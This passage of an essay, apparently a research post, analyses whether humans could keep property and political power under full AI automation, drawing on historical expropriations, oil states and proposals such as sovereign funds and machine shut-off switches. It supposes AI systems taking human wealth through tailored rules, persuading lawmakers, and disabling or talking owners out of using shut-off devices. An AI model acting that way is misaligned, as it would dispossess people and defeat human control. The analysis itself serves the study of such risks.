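The Cherokee had much closer ties to the society that took their land. They adopted a written constitution in 1827, published a newspaper and fought for their rights in American courts. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to white citizens by lottery. The federal army expelled most of the remaining Cherokee in 1838, and thousands died.

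Assadi blames President Andrew Jackson's racism and argues that Indian removal was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other nations learned from it not to trust American promises. There is some evidence for this, since the Seminole of Florida resisted removal from 1835 to 1842 in a war that cost the United States tens of millions of dollars and killed about 1,500 of its soldiers.

But Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) describes how speculators, with money from northern investors, profited from the land that removal opened up, while the federal government paid for the expulsion. The speculators resemble the small coalition in the model, which keeps the proceeds and leaves others with most of the damage. The case also weakens Assadi's claim that a shared legal system would protect people, since the Cherokee won in court and were still expelled.

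British India supports his view better. The British left many Indian princes in place, and more than 500 princely states survived until independence in 1947. But in the decade before 1857, the East India Company annexed several states whose rulers had no heir it would recognise, as well as the rich kingdom of Awadh. These annexations helped provoke the rebellion of 1857. The Crown then took over from the Company and promised to respect the remaining princes' rights. The princes' fear of being next did restrain the British, at least after a destructive war.

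The princes, however, were useful to the British, who relied on them as allies and indirect rulers, as Barbara Ramusack's *The Indian Princes and Their States* (2004) describes. In Assadi's example, the people of northern China were likewise useful to the Mongols, who dropped a plan to turn the region into pasture after an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead. That argument saved the inhabitants because they worked, so it would not save people whose land was worth more without them.

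### Taking property through ordinary rules

AI systems could take some human property and leave the rest. Assadi told AXRP that Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy towards Native Americans had been economically rational, though not necessarily just. He described it as a partly coerced sale of most of their land in return for farming tools and training. Stuart Banner's *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) shows that settlers and governments usually acquired land through purchases and treaties, under rules they increasingly wrote themselves.

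Gradual ways of taking property, such as changing the tax code, do much less damage to trust than violent seizure. If humans held 5% of all wealth and AI systems took half of it, the AI systems would gain 2.5% of all wealth, so they would profit whenever the taking cost them less than that. A violent seizure might cost them 10%, but a change in the tax code might cost almost nothing. The small human share that looked safe in the model is therefore not safe from gradual taking.

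A heavy land tax would be an especially effective way to take most of the value of people's land while leaving them the title. Suppose a plot earns $5,000 a year in rent and investors want a 5% return, so it sells for $100,000. A tax of 90% of the rent would leave the owner with $500 a year and reduce the price to $10,000. The same tax could apply to AI landowners and still hurt people most if people held much of their wealth in land while AI systems held theirs in chips and software.

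A tax on what land could earn would be even harsher. The owner of a family home might owe as much as a data centre could pay for the site, and would have to sell if she had no other income. Many economists already favour taxing land because nobody can respond by producing less of it, so AI systems could make a respectable case for the policy.

Many owners can lose their property while the law makes property more secure, as happened in Bengal under British rule. In 1793 the East India Company recognised local landholders, the zamindars, as owners of their estates and fixed their land tax permanently. But it set the tax at about nine-tenths of the rent they were supposed to collect, and it auctioned the estates of those who missed a payment deadline. Within about two decades, perhaps a third or more of the estates had changed hands.

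Rules that suited machines could have similar effects without a tax. A registry might require owners to answer a challenge to their title within a second, or a court might treat property as abandoned if its owner could not explain how it was being used. AI owners could comply easily, so they would have no reason to fear losing their own property. People could comply only through AI agents, so the security of their property would depend on those agents' loyalty.

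Even rules that cost human owners only an extra 2% of their wealth each year would halve their holdings about every 35 years, relative to what they would otherwise have owned. AI systems could not impose these rules openly while people controlled legislatures and courts, but they might persuade human lawmakers to adopt them as sensible reforms.

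## Whether states would keep protecting owners who do not work

Human property could also become insecure without any AI system trying to take it. When a tenant stops paying or a manager empties a company's bank account, the owner needs a court to rule in her favour and police to enforce the ruling. A legislature can change what she owns by passing a law. Premise 6 therefore requires that states keep serving people after machines do the work, produce the tax revenue and fight the wars.

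### What states have needed from people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve people largely because they cannot function without them. Governments built schools because they wanted skilled workers to tax, and extended political rights because they wanted motivated armies. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order, and human soldiers, who may turn on a ruler who mistreats their families. Kulveit and colleagues think this everyday dependence may matter more than elections, which are a more visible form of control.

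AI could weaken states' dependence on their citizens in several ways at once. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Machines could do the work of police and soldiers, and AI surveillance could detect a revolt before it began. If AI systems also drafted laws and helped decide cases, citizens might need AI help just to understand the rules. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each government has its own reasons to automate. Machines cost less than officials, and rival states are automating too.

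Economic and political power also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying for laws that make replacement easier, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing policy and public opinion. The state could tax AI and pay people an income, but it could then cut off that income, and people could no longer cut off much of the state's revenue with a general strike, as they could today. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution makes people more dependent on the state just as the state has less reason to listen to them.

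Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises another version of the argument, which starts from competition between countries. Until now, a powerful country has needed a strong economy, and a strong economy has needed educated people with a good deal of freedom. Those people then demanded democracy and a share of the wealth. A country with cheap AI workers could be powerful without such people, although existing democracies might last for some time out of habit.

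Owners who pay tax on capital income are not as much safer than other citizens as they may seem, because the government needs their machines more than it needs them. Suppose human-owned data centres earn $100 billion a year and pay $20 billion in tax. A government that seized them could leave the same AI managers in place and collect the full $100 billion. If it took all of people's wages instead, they would stop working and it would soon collect nothing. Owners' main protection is that seizing data centres would frighten investors out of building new ones, but this matters less to a government whose own AI systems can build them.

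### What happened in states that live on oil

Oil states are the closest existing cases. A rentier state is one that lives mainly on payments from abroad, such as oil revenue. The economist Hossein Mahdavy observed in 1970 that such a government could pay for itself without taxing its citizens, which made it more independent of them. Later writers concluded that without taxation there would be no representation.

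*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) finds strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. From 1960 to 1979, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross attributes this to many governments having nationalised their oil industries by then, which gave rulers money that had previously gone to foreign companies. This suggests it matters a good deal whether AI profits go to private owners or straight to the government.

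A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia tested how taxation might make governments more accountable. Villagers monitored officials more closely after a treatment about taxation, but not after one about a windfall. If that result carries over to an AI economy, people who pay tax on their own capital may watch the government more closely than people who receive monthly payments from it.

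Scholars disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data from 1800 to 2006 and found no systematic effect. Andersen and Ross dispute that conclusion because the effect appears once the analysis treats the years after 1980 separately. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the harm is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped some newer democracies elsewhere. Mexico and Indonesia both produced a lot of oil and became democratic. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that oil harms democracy in general, but substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule.

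Countries that were democratic before they found oil have done better. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that had an oil shock with similar countries that did not. Oil reduced democracy in most of the 12 in the long run, but not in those that were already highly democratic. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that a huge discovery has not fundamentally changed politics in Guyana. Brazil's rules allocate offshore royalties to municipalities almost at random. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) find in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* that this money helps incumbents win re-election where institutions are weak.

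The record of oil states is moderately good news for people who already live in strong democracies and bad news for everyone else. But every oil state has needed human officials, soldiers and police, and a fully automated state would not. The fact that Norway's democracy has survived oil wealth is therefore only limited evidence that democracy would survive full automation.

### Why some oil rulers are generous

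Rulers who do not need their people's work sometimes look after them anyway. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s, and each later received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

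Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Oman's rulers faced an organised mass movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they used welfare to reduce its support. Across oil states, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher 15 years later in countries that faced such movements than in those that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because governments treated them as a military problem and could not easily win them over with schools.

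Welfare would cost a rich automated state very little, which makes generosity more likely. But AI would also make repression cheaper, and safer for rulers. Human security forces sometimes defect to the opposition, and a ruler whose machines reliably obeyed would not face that risk.

Rulers can also take benefits back. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes research by Jim Krane on Middle Eastern monarchies that cut energy subsidies and raised taxes. Many academics had thought these governments could not do this, because they relied on such benefits for public support. Eibl and Hertog, however, expect welfare systems to last once they exist, partly because cuts give opponents something to organise around, but that protection depends on people being able to organise.

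### Support for people who do not work

Rich democracies already support many people whose work has little market value. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. They think such transfers could continue indefinitely. The transfers don't depend on anyone needing the recipients' work. When one rich person evades taxes, other taxpayers fund the courts that pursue him, and each of them keeps paying because the same courts would pursue them too.

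States already protect some people who produce nothing, but these people live among workers and voters who care about them. Under full automation, nearly everyone would depend on such protection. A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay comparing humans to retirees replied that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy as an example.

The British aristocracy partly supports that reply, though its political decline was slow. Landowners had lost their economic dominance by the late nineteenth century, but the House of Lords could still block most laws. In 1909 it rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. Parliament removed its power to block such bills two years later, but most hereditary peers kept their seats until 1999. If human owners lost power in a similar way, they might have decades of warning if change came as slowly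 as it did in Britain, but perhaps only a few years in an economy that doubled every year.

### Whether the ability to disrupt is enough

Some economists trace democracy to the power that industrial workers had to stop production. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also get power from being able to destroy things. AI may give more people that ability, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They do not recommend blackmail, but they suggest that societies could, with some imagination, give people enough power to demand a say in laws without giving them enough to ruin the world. They compare this to exercise, which people now have to seek out because their jobs no longer provide it.

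One commenter, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that this leverage would shrink too. Human control of the state depends on human officials, human security forces, elections and the possibility of revolt, and AI would weaken all of these at about the same time as it replaced workers. Biological weapons mainly threaten people, so a state that runs on machines would have less to fear from them. It might even see a large, free population as a danger and try to reduce or confine it. The commenter accepted that violence could still matter in the short term.

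The reply is convincing about biological weapons. The evidence from oil states also suggests that scattered people who can cause harm are not enough to make rulers generous, since the rulers in Eibl and Hertog's study responded to organised movements that might have replaced them. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, add that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can trigger it. A ruler who fears revolt therefore has a reason to share a large part or nothing.

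People could have more useful leverage if they were able to stop machines without hurting each other. Somebody would have to build that ability into the machines while people still had the power to insist on it.

### Why human voters might tax human owners

Owners would not necessarily be safe even if people kept control of the state, because most people own very little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% own no shares. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of the listed shares that American households own, while the poorer half hold 1%.

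Suppose a government takes a tenth of everyone's wealth and divides it equally. Someone with 2% of the average wealth pays 0.2% of the average and receives 10% of it, so their wealth rises almost sixfold. People with jobs might oppose such a tax because they worry about its effect on growth and wages, but people without jobs would have less reason to oppose it.

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier for as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks it quite likely that voters would impose heavy wealth taxes once growth no longer depended on capitalism. He mentions that people who want this could work to keep the government democratic and leave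 the tax to future voters.

This creates a conflict within premise 6. Owners need a state that people control, but such a state has good reasons to take a large part of their property. For humanity's share, what matters is where the property goes. Suppose people own 90 units of capital, AI systems control 10, and the government takes 9 units from the richest people:

- If other people receive the 9 units and keep them, the human share stays at 90%.
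- If the recipients use up the 9 units in consumption, people own 81 of the remaining 91 units, or 89%. A levy like this every year would keep lowering the share.
- If the 9 units go to a public agency that AI systems run for their own ends, people control 81 of 100 units, or 81%.

The tax could also lower the human share by discouraging people from saving. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, because about half of what people leave behind is money they did not live long enough to spend. Taxing that money reduces saving by less than taxing the living does. But if medicine let owners live for centuries, an inheritance tax would raise very little.

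### Capital that can leave

Governments already tax capital more lightly than wages, probably because capital moves more easily than people. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital even more mobile. Equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, so investors can move their capital by building the replacement elsewhere. They would not need a skilled local workforce, and might eventually build in international waters or in space, where no government collects taxes.

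The loss of revenue could be severe. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of capital earning 25% a year, and one of them taxes a fifth of the returns. If owners kept reinvesting in the taxing country, its capital would grow to about 740 units in ten years, and the tax would raise 37 units a year. If they instead sent all new investment to the other country, the taxing country would still have 100 units of capital and raise 5 a year, while the other country would have more than 2,100 units.

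A government can instead tax its residents on everything they own, wherever it is. In 2010 the United States pushed Swiss banks to report American account holders by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that refused. The threat worked because the banks needed access to a much larger economy. Trammell and Patel warn that under full automation, a tax haven might attract so much capital that it outgrows the countries trying to punish it.

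Taxing residents could also reduce the human share. Governments can tax human owners where they live, but they may be unable to identify a resident owner of AI-controlled capital. If people paid a fifth of their returns in tax, the recipients spent the money, and AI-controlled capital went untaxed, the human share would shrink as fast as if people had spent that fifth themselves.

Land cannot be moved abroad, so governments could tax it more safely than assets that can. But a tax on land and other natural resources cannot raise more than those resources earn, which is currently about 5% of all income.

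In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing AI where customers use it. Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, and AI companies usually charge by the token. With a 10% token tax, a customer's country would collect 10 cents for every dollar the customer spent on tokens, even if the data centre were abroad. Cloud companies would check the token counts for the tax authorities.

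This would make it harder for AI companies to avoid tax by moving their profits. But the tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a business that used AI to run a factory would not pay it. The tax would therefore fall mainly on what people consume and would hardly slow the growth of AI-controlled capital. Irwin and colleagues designed it for an economy in which people are still the main consumers, and it suits that economy better than one in which AI systems accumulate their own wealth.

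### Ways to give everyone a claim on capital

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control over capital they give to citizens. Private philanthropy gives the least. Robot owners might expect each other to donate something every year, but a single shock could end the custom, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. The other schemes in their ranking support different premises of the argument for a fixed human share:

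| Scheme | What people get | Premises it supports | Premises it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Regular cash from the state | Saving (2), if people invest some of it | Starting ownership (1), returns (3), leakage (4), control (5), security (6) |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The benefits of shares that the state owns | Starting ownership (1), saving (2), returns (3) | Leakage (4), control (5), security (6) |
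| Capital grants | Shares in their own names | Starting ownership (1), partly security (6) | Saving (2), returns (3), leakage (4), control (5) |
| Capital grants with shut-off devices | Shares or machines, and a way to stop the machines | Starting ownership (1), partly control (5) and security (6) | Saving (2), returns (3), leakage (4) |

With a basic income, people influence capital only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate companies, unless they use the cash to buy shares or a family farm. Many would probably save too little, which is one reason for the state to provide capital directly. Trammell and Ho give two others. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, and a large public fund might invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

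### How public funds pay and vote

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns. It avoids much of the problem of mobile capital, because a state with 20% of a company's shares gets 20% of its dividends wherever the company builds its factories. The state can also vote the shares.

Norway's fund invests the country's oil revenue abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government spends money from the fund on public services rather than sending cheques to citizens. It aims to withdraw no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which it puts at about 3% of the fund a year. This rule would strongly support premise 2, because if returns rose to 25% and the limit stayed at 3%, the fund would reinvest 88% of its returns.

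The managers of Norway's sovereign wealth fund work for the country's central bank and vote at thousands of company meetings a year. Their votes rarely decide the outcome, partly because the fund may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares. In November 2025 they voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion, but it passed with more than 75% of the vote. Norwegian citizens influence such votes only indirectly, by electing the parliament that sets the fund's rules.

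Alaska's oil-revenue fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Residents cannot sell their claim, leave it to their children, or vote the fund's shares. The governor appoints the board that oversees the investments. During a budget crisis in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, even though nearly every voter receives it. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year and ruled that the legislature has to approve the money each year.

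A public fund also puts a great deal of wealth in one place, and whoever takes over the state gains control of it. Ross suggests that autocrats can use such funds to keep their supporters loyal when strong challengers appear. A fund therefore helps humans keep control most where the state is already accountable.

States can own parts of technology companies without gaining much control over them. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It received no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Taxpayers can still gain if the shares rise.

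Another way to share AI profits is to cap investors' returns, as OpenAI originally did. Its investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to a nonprofit. If an early investment of $1 billion had grown to $1 trillion, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received $900 billion. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it dropped the cap and instead gave the nonprofit about 26% of the shares. Under both arrangements, the public's benefit depends on the people who run the nonprofit.

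### Shares for every citizen

Capital grants would give people their own shares, so they would receive dividends and shareholder votes directly rather than through the state. A government that wanted the shares would have to take them from every voter at once, which would be harder than cutting a budget item. But the protection would be partial, because voters could still tax people who owned much more, even with equal grants, and the government would still run the courts and registries that record who owns what.

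The United States has begun a small programme to give people capital. Under a 2025 law, the government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. With about 3.6 million births a year, this costs about $3.6 billion annually, less than 0.01% of the value of the American stock market. A programme that made ordinary people the main owners of capital would have to be thousands of times larger.

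A ban on early withdrawals also supports premise 2, because people cannot sell the shares and spend the money. A permanent ban would protect the human share better but would turn the grant into something like a pension. It would also give people little additional control, because the managers of such funds normally vote the shares. Trammell and Ho note that a sovereign fund with large holdings might give citizens more influence over companies than they would have as scattered individual owners. They also mention new kinds of shares that would let minority shareholders veto some changes to company policy.

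### Machines that owners can switch off

The scheme with the most control would give citizens valuable equipment with devices that let them direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and that badly designed devices could be extremely dangerous, but they use the idea to show what physical control over capital would involve. People could switch off machines to pressure a government or company, much as workers now strike.

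Such devices could protect even a large human share, while the fear of losing trust in property does not. When humans own 90% of all wealth, AI systems would gain from seizing it even if the fighting destroyed a tenth of the total. If the devices destroyed at least 89% of the human property during the seizure, the AI systems would gain nothing. Owners would have little reason not to use the devices, because they would be losing the property anyway.

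The devices would be harder to use in an ordinary dispute. An owner who switches off her machine gives up its income, while everyone else shares the benefit of her protest. Unions solve a similar problem with strike funds and solidarity, and machine owners would need something like them. They would also need to know when to act, because a false report could lead millions of people to shut down power stations they depend on, and a hidden diversion of profits might go unnoticed.

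The devices must also keep working against systems that know more about machines than the owners do. An AI manager could disable a switch during a software update, or persuade the owner that using it would be a disaster. Simple mechanical switches would be harder to tamper with, but the owner would have to be near the machine to use one, and a government could station guards around it.

Building new machines without switches could make the existing switches irrelevant, even if nobody tampered with them. If 10% of machines had switches, the number of machines doubled every year, and no new ones had them, only 0.3% would have switches after five years. A law could require switches on every new machine, but owners would then depend on the state to enforce it.
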